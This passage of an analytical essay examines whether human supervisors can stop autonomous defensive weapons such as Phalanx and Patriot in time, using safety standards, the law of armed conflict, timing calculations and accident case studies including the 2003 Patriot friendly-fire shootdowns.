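- **No safety impact:** the software neither controls anything hazardous nor supplies safety information.

The safety standard uses "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" differently from the Directive. A gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under the Directive, but under the safety standard its firing software is "autonomous" only if nothing can catch an error in time. If something can, the software is "semi-autonomous", even though no person selects the target.

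The categories come much closer than the Directive to comparing the time to stop with the time to harm. The semi-autonomous category also requires *independent* mechanisms for software that controls hardware, and a sailor probably doesn't qualify if he can see only the radar picture that misled the program.

For displays that need immediate action, the standard assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time needed for an adequate response. Read literally, this means the operator never has more time than needed. The drafters presumably meant that the time needed does not exceed the time available.

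Suppose a ship's gun has software that could mistake a friendly helicopter for a missile. People could die, so the severity is catastrophic. If the crew has no time to step in, the software is in the autonomous category, and the combination gives a criticality index of 1, the strictest. Engineers must then analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests.

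Suppose the crew does have time, and the engineers agree to count the crew as an independent safeguard. The software moves to the semi-autonomous category, but the index is still 1. It becomes 2 only if the gun can't fire until a person completes the command and there are also redundant safeguards. The engineers may then skip the analysis of the code, but must do everything else.

The result is different if the worst outcome is the loss of a $5 million drone with nobody hurt, which is rated critical, one step below catastrophic. The index is then 1 if nobody can step in and 2 if somebody can. But when a mistake could kill, a supervisor who can intervene in time does not reduce the testing at all. The veto counts for much less in the safety engineers' index than in the Directive's exemptions.

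A programme can also leave the checks for index 1 incomplete, but it then has to record a high risk. The programme manager decides whether to pay to complete them or to seek formal acceptance of that risk, which the service's acquisition executive would have to sign under the 2013 rules.

Change 1 brought civilian harm into the standard. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for protecting civilians called for safety reviews of future weapons to cover features such as "pre-planned post-launch abort", which is about as close as the documents come to requiring a way to stop a munition in flight. The changes that Hales listed were milder, and none of them requires a weapon to have an abort function. They added a definition of civilian harm and made programmes identify any requirements on it, in a list that also includes occupational noise standards.

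### The duty to call off an attack

The law of armed conflict separately limits harm to civilians through the *proportionality rule*. Commanders may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule sets no fixed threshold, so some civilian deaths can be lawful if the advantage is large enough, and even a small amount of damage can be unlawful if there is almost no advantage.

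The main treaty text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(b), the rule still applies after the decision to attack. Those responsible must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The Protocol counts defensive fire as an attack, so the rule also covers a gun that shoots at incoming missiles.

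With a supervised weapon, the duty to stop an attack depends on what "becomes apparent" to the person watching. If the screen shows an airliner as a missile, the mistake isn't apparent to that person, and the duty hasn't arisen. Even when the mistake is plain, it may be too late to stop the attack. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty falls only on people with the authority and the practical possibility of cancelling or suspending the attack. That limit is sensible for a soldier who learns of the mistake after the missile has landed. With a very fast weapon, it could leave nobody under the duty, although the general obligation to take feasible precautions when choosing and setting up the weapon would remain.

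The United States signed Additional Protocol I in 1977 but never ratified it, and in 1987 President Reagan declined to ask the Senate to approve it. The country still accepts the proportionality rule as binding and accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, which can include calling off an attack when new information arrives. The 2023 Directive requires operators to follow the law of war and "applicable treaties", so American crews must follow those rules. Article 57(2)(b) does not bind them as a treaty obligation, though it does bind most of the NATO allies they fight beside.

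### One aircraft lost, one ship saved

In one hypothetical case, a ship's gun destroys an incoming missile and, moments later, shoots down a friendly military helicopter with three people on board. Without the gun, the missile would probably have sunk the ship.

Under the safety standard, this is a catastrophic mishap. Saving the ship doesn't offset it, because the severity scale measures only harm. But the loss may be within the risk that officials accepted. If they signed for a "remote" risk, they accepted a mishap they could reasonably expect to happen somewhere in the fleet. One crash wouldn't prove their estimate wrong, but they would need to review it.

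Shooting the helicopter by mistake probably doesn't breach the proportionality rule. The crew are not civilians, so their deaths don't count under the rule. The Protocol also defines an attack as violence against the adversary, and a lawyer could argue that a mistaken shot at one's own side isn't an attack. Deaths aboard a civilian aircraft would count, but the rule concerns the harm people expected given the information they had, so a reasonable mistake may break no rule, however many people die.

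Under the 2023 Directive, the helicopter incident is clearly an unintended engagement, but it is much less clear whether the damage was "unacceptable". A commander who had told the crew to keep the gun off while helicopters were landing would say it was, while one who had ordered them to protect the ship above almost everything else might disagree.

Damage can also be unacceptable even when its severity is negligible. Say a gun on land is firing at a drifting balloon that its crew now knows to be harmless, and the falling rounds will break roofs in a nearby town. If the repairs cost $90,000 and nobody is hurt, the severity is negligible. The crew would still have to stop firing, because there is no military advantage left to justify any damage.

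I don't think any of these yardsticks is simply mistaken.

The safety standard is for deciding whether to field a weapon, and the proportionality rule is for deciding whether to fire it. What the Directive's phrase covers can depend on a commander's priorities. Judging whether a supervisor could have stepped in requires a fixed end point that can be timed, and the most practical one is the first hit on a person or aircraft that nobody meant to attack. This is a strict test, and some commanders would accept more damage to save a ship.

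## Close-in guns: how many seconds the supervisor has

Once a Phalanx opens fire on the wrong aircraft, the first rounds arrive in a second or two. If the supervisor, a sailor at the panel, has to stop the gun before it hits a person or aircraft that nobody meant to attack, the sailor almost certainly can't react fast enough after the shooting starts. The sailor has a better chance while the gun is still tracking, depending on what the panel shows and how quickly the sailor understands it.

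### How the gun aims and what the sailor sees

General Dynamics, which makes the Phalanx gun and its ammunition feed, says in its data sheet *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2017) that each mount has two radars. The search radar scans for moving objects around the ship. When the program classes one as a threat, the tracking radar locks on and measures its position and speed precisely enough to aim the gun. The mount turns, and the gun fires when the target is in range.

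The radar then tracks the bullets as well as the target. The computer measures how far the bullets are missing by and corrects the aim, a method called closed-loop spotting. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes the system as steering a stream of armour-piercing projectiles towards the target. The method corrects aim very well but can't correct a mistaken identification, so it also makes the gun more likely to hit a friendly helicopter that has been misidentified as a threat.

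Separate systems usually handle finding, tracking and shooting at a target, according to the Department of Defense. The Phalanx combines these tasks, which saves time but also means one misleading radar picture can affect every step, including the check on whether the target has been destroyed.

In manual mode, the sailor at the panel sees a recommendation to fire and can hold fire by doing nothing. In automatic mode, the sailor has to act to hold fire, either by overriding the gun to take it off a target or by taking it out of automatic mode. Crews also use a standby setting, in which the gun is switched on but does not engage targets.

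Newer versions have an infrared camera on the mount, so the crew can look at some targets instead of relying only on radar. The US Navy says the newer Block 1B engages missiles and aircraft automatically but uses a "man-in-the-loop" system against fast boats, helicopters and small aircraft flown by terrorists. A person has more time to check these targets because they are slower than missiles, and more reason to check them because they are easier to confuse with something harmless.

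The land version, known as C-RAM or Centurion, defends bases and fires explosive tracer rounds instead of the solid armour-piercing ones used at sea. A mortar bomb is usually in the air for well under a minute, so the supervisor has a similar problem to the one at sea. There are also more friendly aircraft nearby, which may include the base's own helicopters and drones, and people live under the line of fire.

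### The condition for a working veto

A veto works only if the time to stop is shorter than the time to harm. Written out step by step, the condition is:

*time to notice + time to judge + time to act + time to transmit + time to halt < time to harm*

On a ship, the first sign of trouble might be the gun turning towards a part of the sky where a helicopter is due. The supervisor then has to decide whether this is a mistake or a response to a real missile. Transmission takes almost no time when the panel is wired to a gun on the same ship. The last step, halting, includes the flight time of any bullets already fired.

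Early models have a published muzzle velocity of about 1,100 metres per second and a published effective range of about 1.5 kilometres. A bullet therefore takes at least 1.4 seconds to reach a target at that range, and somewhat longer in practice because it slows down. At 75 rounds a second, about 100 bullets can still be in flight when the gun stops firing.

In a real attack, the crew's time depends on how far away the radar can detect the missile. A radar can't detect a missile below the horizon. The missile comes into view at a distance, in kilometres, of roughly 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and the missile's heights in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile skimming at 5 metres, this is a little over 27 kilometres, which the missile covers in about 90 seconds at 300 metres per second.

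This speed is realistic. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* gives the speed of the Iraqi Silkworm missile fired at the battleship USS Missouri in 1991 as 605 knots, or about 311 metres per second. But for most of the 90 seconds, the missile is a target for the ship's longer-range defences. It crosses the last 1.5 kilometres, where the Phalanx is effective, in about 5 seconds. A missile flying at 850 metres per second, two and a half times the speed of sound, would cover the whole distance in 32 seconds and the last 1.5 kilometres in under 2.

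These numbers are why crews use automatic mode, but they aren't enough to work out how long a supervisor has to save a friendly aircraft, because the aircraft is usually slower than the missile. A jet at 340 knots takes about 8.5 seconds to fly 1.5 kilometres. If the gun starts tracking the jet ten seconds before it comes into range, a supervisor who sees this and understands it has more than eleven seconds before the first hit. A supervisor whose first warning is the noise of the gun has between one and two seconds, or less than half a second if the jet is only 500 metres away.

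A supervisor who is too late to prevent the first hit can still limit further firing. The table shows how many rounds the gun fires before it stops, and the share of its 1,550-round magazine this uses at the faster rate.

| Time from first shot to last | Rounds at 3,000 a minute | Rounds at 4,500 a minute | Share of magazine at 4,500 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 50 | 75 | 5% |
| 2 seconds | 100 | 150 | 10% |
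| 5 seconds | 250 | 375 | 24% |
| 10 seconds | 500 | 750 | 48% |
| 20 seconds | 1,000 | 1,500 | 97% |

A two-second reaction is quick for someone who has to notice the error, work out what it means and press something. It still lets the gun fire 150 rounds, which is plenty to destroy an aircraft. It also keeps 90% of the magazine from following. A supervisor who needs twenty seconds achieves almost nothing, because the gun is nearly empty by then. (The gun normally ends each engagement by itself, so these figures describe a gun that fails to do so.)

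The table applies an argument about autonomous weapons in general from *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* by Scharre (2016), who had earlier helped write the Pentagon's policy on them. He argued that the harm from a failing weapon depends on how much it can do before a person regains control. If a person must approve each target, the weapon can do little damage before the person notices that something is wrong and refuses the next one. An autonomous weapon may keep attacking until somebody intervenes, so the delay before intervention matters much more, as Gizmodo explained in its summary.

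A weapon's risk therefore depends on how long a failure lasts as well as how often it happens. A gun that fails rarely but can't be stopped for twenty seconds may be more dangerous than one that fails more often but can be stopped in one second. Scharre's argument also includes limits that don't depend on the supervisor, such as magazine size, since a gun that runs out of ammunition stops firing even if nobody intervenes.

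In a later presentation, Scharre (2018) listed a "runaway gun" among the risks of autonomy, along with failures that repeat across many systems. If four guns on a ship run the same program and make the same mistake, they fire a combined 300 rounds a second, and one sailor with one switch may not be able to stop them all.

### Four accidents

When Horowitz (2016) surveyed human-supervised autonomous weapons, there were only a small number, and many of them were close-in guns. Accidents involving these guns are therefore some of the best evidence on whether anyone can stop one in time. But the known cases will make supervision look worse than it is, because when a sailor stops a gun from firing at a friendly helicopter, there is no wreck and probably no news story.

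In October 1989, during a gunnery exercise about 80 miles off Norfolk, Virginia, rounds or fragments from the Phalanx gun on the amphibious ship USS El Paso hit another amphibious ship, the USS Iwo Jima, killing its navigator and injuring another sailor. The Navy doesn't appear to have published a full investigation. Most histories of the gun repeat an account in which the Phalanx shot down a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea with the Iwo Jima behind it.

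If that account is right, the gun was in automatic mode and did roughly what its designers intended, since a falling drone is still a moving object near the ship. A supervisor had a chance to stop the gun between the first burst, which was correct, and the second, which was dangerous. But that interval probably lasted a few seconds at most, and a sailor watching the drone would have had to notice where the other ship was. Setting the gun beforehand so that it couldn't fire towards the Iwo Jima would have been much safer.

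The USS Jarrett accident happened in combat on 25 February 1991, when Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm missile at allied warships off Kuwait. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot the missile down. The USS Missouri had launched chaff, strips of material that reflect radar and draw missiles away from a ship. According to the US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode when it "malfunctioned and fired a quick burst at the chaff". The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit his ship from two to three miles away. One went through a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

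The US Department of Defense's *TAB F* describes the same event as an accidental discharge of four or five shells. At either of the gun's firing rates, five shells take a tenth of a second or less, which is too fast for any supervisor to interrupt. The number may be wrong, since it would mean that nearly every round hit a ship the gun wasn't aiming at, from well beyond its effective range. Perhaps somebody mistook the number of hits for the number of shots fired. But even a burst of fifty rounds would have lasted only about a second.

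The Pentagon wrote both accounts for an inquiry into depleted uranium ammunition, which may be why neither explains the malfunction. The gun may have had no fault for a sailor to find, because its program may simply have classed a cloud of chaff as a threat. The crew could have prevented the accident by keeping the gun out of automatic mode, but a missile was on its way at the time.

The Missouri's crew made the same choice, switching four Phalanxes from standby to automatic engagement, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. None of them fired. At least five guns were therefore in automatic mode around the same missile and chaff, and one fired at the wrong target. It's hard to judge reliability from five guns in one engagement, but whatever caused the Jarrett's error did not make all of them fire.

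In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri's Phalanx gun shot down an American A-6E Intruder instead of the target the jet was towing. Both crew members ejected and survived. A Japanese official at first suggested a mechanical problem, according to the Associated Press story *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (The Virginian-Pilot, 1996).

The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that Japan's investigators blamed the gunnery officer for ordering the crew to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and the captain for failing to catch the mistake. The published accounts don't give the gun's mode, but an officer had decided to shoot, so requiring human approval would not have been enough to save the aircraft.

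The crew may have had half a second or more than 20 seconds to separate the plane from the target, because accounts of the cable's length differ. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, the longer cable would have put the target about 23 seconds behind the plane, and the gunnery officer only had to wait. With the shorter one, the gap was about half a second, too short for anyone to time the order safely. In either case, the captain's best chance to intervene was before the order, because the gun fired 50 rounds a second once it started.

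Journalists and campaigners often cite the fourth accident as a case of a robot gun firing out of control. On 12 October 2007, nine South African soldiers died and 15 were injured at the Lohatlha training ground when an Oerlikon, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, fired along a line of other guns. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported the next day that the gun had fired hundreds of shells in all directions until its magazines were empty. In this account, a female officer tried to shut it down but couldn't because of a computer fault.

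The official account is very different. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, the defence minister, Lekota (2007), told parliament that the crews had set all eight guns to manual and were firing at targets on the ground. In that mode, the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in place. He said the gun at the right-hand end stopped working and technicians repaired it. When the crew fired again, it swung fully to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots "in under a second". The nearest gun was 20 metres away.

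The official timing doesn't quite fit the gun's reported rate of fire. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quotes Lekota as saying that the burst lasted one-eighth of a second. But Hosken and colleagues give the rate of fire as 550 rounds a minute, at which 15 to 20 shots take about two seconds. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports eight shells in two seconds. Even two seconds, the longest of these figures, is too short for a person to see the barrel move, understand what is happening and stop it, and the first shells had hit the next gun well before then.

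A board of inquiry concluded in January 2008 that the cause was mechanical. A part linking the hand-motor selector to the gearbox that turns the gun had broken, and inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of that type, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. The minister said a pin had also failed on a gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it.

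Some people did not accept this as the whole explanation. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht he was sure somebody had been negligent. He said the gun seemed to have lacked end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside a set arc and cut its power if it starts to. An opposition politician, Pieter Groenewald, raised a similar point about the gun's fixed safety pins in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*. A ministry spokesman told the Mail & Guardian that the government was unlikely to release the whole report, so outsiders couldn't check the board's reasoning.

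The two explanations are compatible, because a broken part could have let the gun swing and a missing end-stop could have let it swing too far. Neither involves a program selecting targets, so Lohatlha is poor evidence about autonomous targeting, but it is good evidence about how little time a supervisor has. Under any of the disputed timings, a person with a switch would have been too slow to stop the gun, while a steel stop that technicians had fitted before the exercise would have kept it from swinging too far.

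### Whether the attack is too fast for the veto

The exemption for defending crewed ships and bases covers only time-critical and saturation attacks, so it seems to rely on the human veto when the veto is least effective. A person could approve the shots if the crew had time to check each target, but without that time the same person probably can't veto them either.

The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* points out that autonomous weapons could kill friendly troops much faster than people can intervene, and that this gives armed forces a reason to keep a human in the chain as a fail-safe. But the same speed makes that person less likely to stop the weapon in time.

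Defenders of automatic guns can reply that people also die when a gun responds too slowly. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The captain said he had kept the ship's Phalanx gun in manual mode and didn't have time to switch it to automatic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. In the U.S. Naval Institute's timeline, the crew put the gun in standby at about 9.08 p.m., and a lookout reported a missile at 9.09. The manual setting may not fully explain why the gun didn't stop the missiles, because officials told the newspaper that it should have sounded an alarm even in that mode and apparently didn't.

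The destroyer USS Gravely had a better result in the Red Sea on 30 January 2024. Its Phalanx shot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile, US officials told CNN. A missile flying at the speed of the 1991 Silkworm covers a mile in just over five seconds. The officials didn't say which mode the gun was in, but automatic mode is meant for this sort of attack, and asking a sailor to approve the shot would have used up some of those seconds.

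Both cases are good arguments for letting the gun fire by itself, but weaker arguments for skipping senior review. The review happens before development and fielding, so it doesn't affect how quickly the gun responds to a missile. Delay from the review matters only if it keeps a needed gun off a ship, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

A better reply is that the veto can stop a gun that keeps firing or turns to a second wrong target, even if it doesn't stop the first burst. On the earlier figures, a supervisor who reacts in two seconds prevents up to 1,400 of 1,550 rounds, which could limit the loss to one aircraft instead of several. If the usual account of the El Paso accident is right, a veto might have helped there, because the second burst was the fatal one.

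But it didn't help there, and it would have made little difference in the other three accidents. The Jarrett's gun stopped by itself. It took only one burst to bring down the Intruder and one to kill nine people at Lohatlha. If the strict test is whether the supervisor can prevent the first unintended hit, a veto that stops only the second burst fails. Halting the whole gun during a saturation attack may also leave the ship open to the next missile.

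Another reply is that a person decides when the gun may fire by itself. In 1988, when a Silkworm missile appeared to be heading for an American convoy in the Persian Gulf, the crews had already set the Phalanx to fire automatically if it came close, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship*. Setting the gun in advance is real control, and probably better than a veto, because a commander can also keep helicopters away and prevent the gun from firing in directions where friendly ships are sailing.

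If deciding when to switch a weapon on were enough, nearly every autonomous weapon would deserve the exemption, including the radar-hunting Harpy, which a person decides when to launch but has no role in afterwards. The Directive requires more than that. Choosing the moment also doesn't remove the risk of a mistake. Crews switch to automatic when a missile is coming, which is also when the air is full of chaff, other ships' missiles and friendly aircraft. The Jarrett's gun fired at the wrong thing in those conditions.

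The most convincing reply is that close-in guns have a short range. A Phalanx is effective to about 1.5 kilometres, so it can't hit a distant airliner, and it has about twenty seconds of ammunition at the higher rate. Both limits hold even if the supervisor isn't paying attention. On Scharre's measure, the most harm it could do is fairly small, although stray bullets can fly several times farther than the effective range, as when some hit the Missouri. Most of the people within effective range are also on the gun's own side: the ship's crew and those aboard helicopters landing on it or vessels sailing beside it.

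I find this argument persuasive for the Phalanx, but it justifies light review by the gun's limited range and magazine. The exemption requires an operator who can step in, but it doesn't limit range or magazine size. A missile battery that can reach aircraft tens of kilometres away could also qualify, and a mistake there could kill people who had no idea they were near a weapon.

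## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: two friendly aircraft shot down

Patriot is a missile battery that the US Army first fielded in January 1984 and uses against aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. In automatic mode, it picks targets and fires by itself, and the crew can only veto. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. At least one of the crews had about a minute to decide, far longer than a sailor at a Phalanx panel gets, and still fired.

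### How a track becomes a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control cabin, where two soldiers sit at radar screens. One of them "hooks" a track with a joystick to start identifying it, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a Texas television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battalion. A battalion command centre collects tracks from several batteries and sends orders to those batteries.

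Patriot's computer classifies an object mainly by how it flies. For a ballistic missile, the screen also shows where the missile came from and where it will land. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, appears as an object flying straight at the battery.

The computer also uses *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which a ground station sends a coded signal and a transponder on the aircraft replies. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two versions, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken.

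In semi-automatic mode, Patriot doesn't fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. In either mode, the crew can abort a missile in flight. The crew can also leave the computer in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile can launch until somebody returns a launcher to "ready".

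Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks, and early studies suggested that its logic was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual cases badly. The Army at first told crews not to use the mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War they needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complicated for people to run by hand. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all or nothing. Once a crew switches it on, an operator can influence what it does at only a few points.

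In 2003, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It had no role against aircraft, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Patriot shot down the two friendly jets because they appeared on its screens as missiles, not because anyone took them for Iraqi aircraft.

### The Tornado, 23 March

A Royal Air Force Tornado, the second aircraft of a pair, was flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's board of inquiry.

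The jet's Mode 4 IFF transponder probably failed hours before the shootdown. It worked when ground crew checked it before engine start, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a failed power supply. Some such failures produced no cockpit warning, so the navigator, who checked the switches at the right times and found them set correctly, had no reason to suspect a fault. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but a crew could use them only if it knew its IFF had failed.

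A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no data link to show it the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes either. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though they might not have helped if the jet's whole transponder had lost power.

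The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft. As it began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed it as one heading directly at the battery. The crew sent an IFF signal and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. At 02:48 local time, the missile hit the jet at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

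Waiting would probably have saved the jet's crew, because the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to "engage early and to trust the Patriot system" and to recognise generic threats, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the symbol had correctly shown a threat, a Patriot crew that waited might have lost their radar and perhaps their lives.

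The stopping-time condition from the previous section fails here at detection, which is unusual. A minute is plenty of time to press a button, but the crew never noticed an error because the symbol, the heading and the lack of a transponder reply were consistent with one another.

It isn't clear whether the crew failed to veto this shot or approved it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic". But according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, and the summary doesn't specify which mode the system was in.

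American and British investigators emphasized different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the transponder, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed about the transponder and the rules, but listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Five others concerned the Patriot: the computer's criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The computer's criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board thought the criteria should have reflected what Iraq was known to have.

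About two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents in the Texas National Security Review.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. This safeguard failed within about ten days, when a Patriot battery shot down a second friendly aircraft.

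Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Central Command published a summary of what followed, which The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported:

1. A Patriot battery identified one of the jets as an Iraqi missile and told the command centre.
2. The command centre also designated the track as a missile.
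3. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front line, detected a missile too, and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target.
4. With two batteries and the centre in agreement, the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".
5. The centre gave an order, and two Patriot missiles launched.

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was 30. He died.

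Accounts differ on what the order in the fifth step was. In the Post's version, the centre ordered the launch. Hawley writes that the tactical director at the centre said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that crews should prepare, leaving the decision to fire open. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to come off standby fired. The director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes a line from the official summary that fits Hawley's version better, that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status".

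The accounts also disagree about what the radars had detected. According to Central Command's summary, the operators mistook the jet for a missile, but the summary doesn't explain how. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference created a false missile track. The Patriot interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, searched for a ballistic missile and found White's aircraft instead. If Hawley is right, the state of White's transponder hardly mattered, since a false track has no transponder to answer.

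The data links, which the Tornado's attackers had lacked, worked here and may have made things worse. Agreement among three posts is strong confirmation only if their errors are independent, and interference between radars could have misled all three. The Army had some warning of this. Riggs cites an internal Army report, posted online by mistake, that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion and that nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

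No official source states how long the crew had to decide. Riggs's unnamed Army sources said it was seconds. They also said that a crew could press a tab to see whether a track was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but that the Patriot missiles had launched before anyone checked.

The same sources described two occasions when supervision worked. Minutes after White's death, the other F/A-18 began to appear as a missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. That crew had orders to launch, but it had more time, and its officers waited to examine the flight data and didn't fire. The next day, the battery that had killed White saw fifteen missile symbols at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and was allowed to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. This evidence is second-hand and hard to check because none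 of the battalion's data recorders was working. If it's accurate, the first crew was helped by having more time, and the second by a distrust of the system that came from White's death the night before.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director, saying there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The crew believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile, so they had no reason to call the interceptor back. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

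### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared much less information than commanders tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's software, displays and procedures suited a heavy missile attack, not a war in which almost everything in the sky was friendly.

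Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every ballistic missile it engaged. Patriot units engaged eleven targets in all, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. Measured against sorties, the same two shootdowns are an error rate of one in 20,500, which makes the system look much more reliable.

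An operator who has watched the system handle thousands of friendly jets correctly will reasonably come to trust it, but also needs to know how often a missile symbol is really a missile. When real missiles are rare, even a tiny error rate makes a large share of the alarms false. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If that is roughly right, a missile symbol alone was poor evidence of an attack, even allowing for the many false tracks that crews learned to dismiss. In a heavy missile attack, a crew that trusted the symbol would usually be right, because most alarms would be real.

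The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would need new software and displays as well as training.

### Why the crews trusted it

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory what had gone wrong and how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley wasn't surprised by the shootdowns. In 1992 he had written a paper warning the Army about relying on the automatic mode, and years later an Army investigator told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. By his account, the Army's trust in Patriot went back to the first Gulf War, when there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no losses. The Army was very pleased with the system, and afterward it used less experienced crews and trained them less.

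In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley separated what the designers did from what the crews did. The designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to watch the computer and override it when it was wrong, a job people do badly. The crews showed automation bias, which psychologists have also studied in the laboratory. Hawley did not blame them much, because they had done what the Army trained them to do and their commanders encouraged.

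Hawley's main remedy is to build crews' expertise by having them practise repeatedly on hard cases, with expert instructors, until they know when to doubt the computer. The Army's own board had criticised Patriot training for teaching rote drills at the expense of critical thinking. Hawley estimates that becoming merely competent takes several years of full-time work, and the Army usually moves people on before then. His team tried the approach with soldiers from a Patriot unit and reported good results, although it was judging its own course. Units later got access to more training equipment, but the Army largely ignored the teaching method, which he considered more important.

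Training can't be the whole answer. The IFF weakness was known from exercises, and *Machine Failing* attributes its persistence to how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors settle the design early, and soldiers don't try it until it is nearly finished. By then it is too late or too expensive to change much, and the crew has to cope with the remaining flaws. Hawley makes the same criticism.

By 2017 Hawley had become more pessimistic about supervision. He no longer knew what "adequately trained" would mean for this job, and he called reliable human control of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". The exemption of supervised weapons from senior review depends on that expectation. He also wrote that developers and users said they had met the existing requirement for "positive human control" when they had little more than "a warm body at the system's control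 station". Hawley is one specialist writing mostly about the Patriot, but few people have watched its crews for as long.

### The case for Patriot

The strongest evidence in Patriot's favour is its record against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success against the nine that threatened defended areas, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The Board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". According to Riggs, Army commanders credited the first interception with protecting a camp of 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

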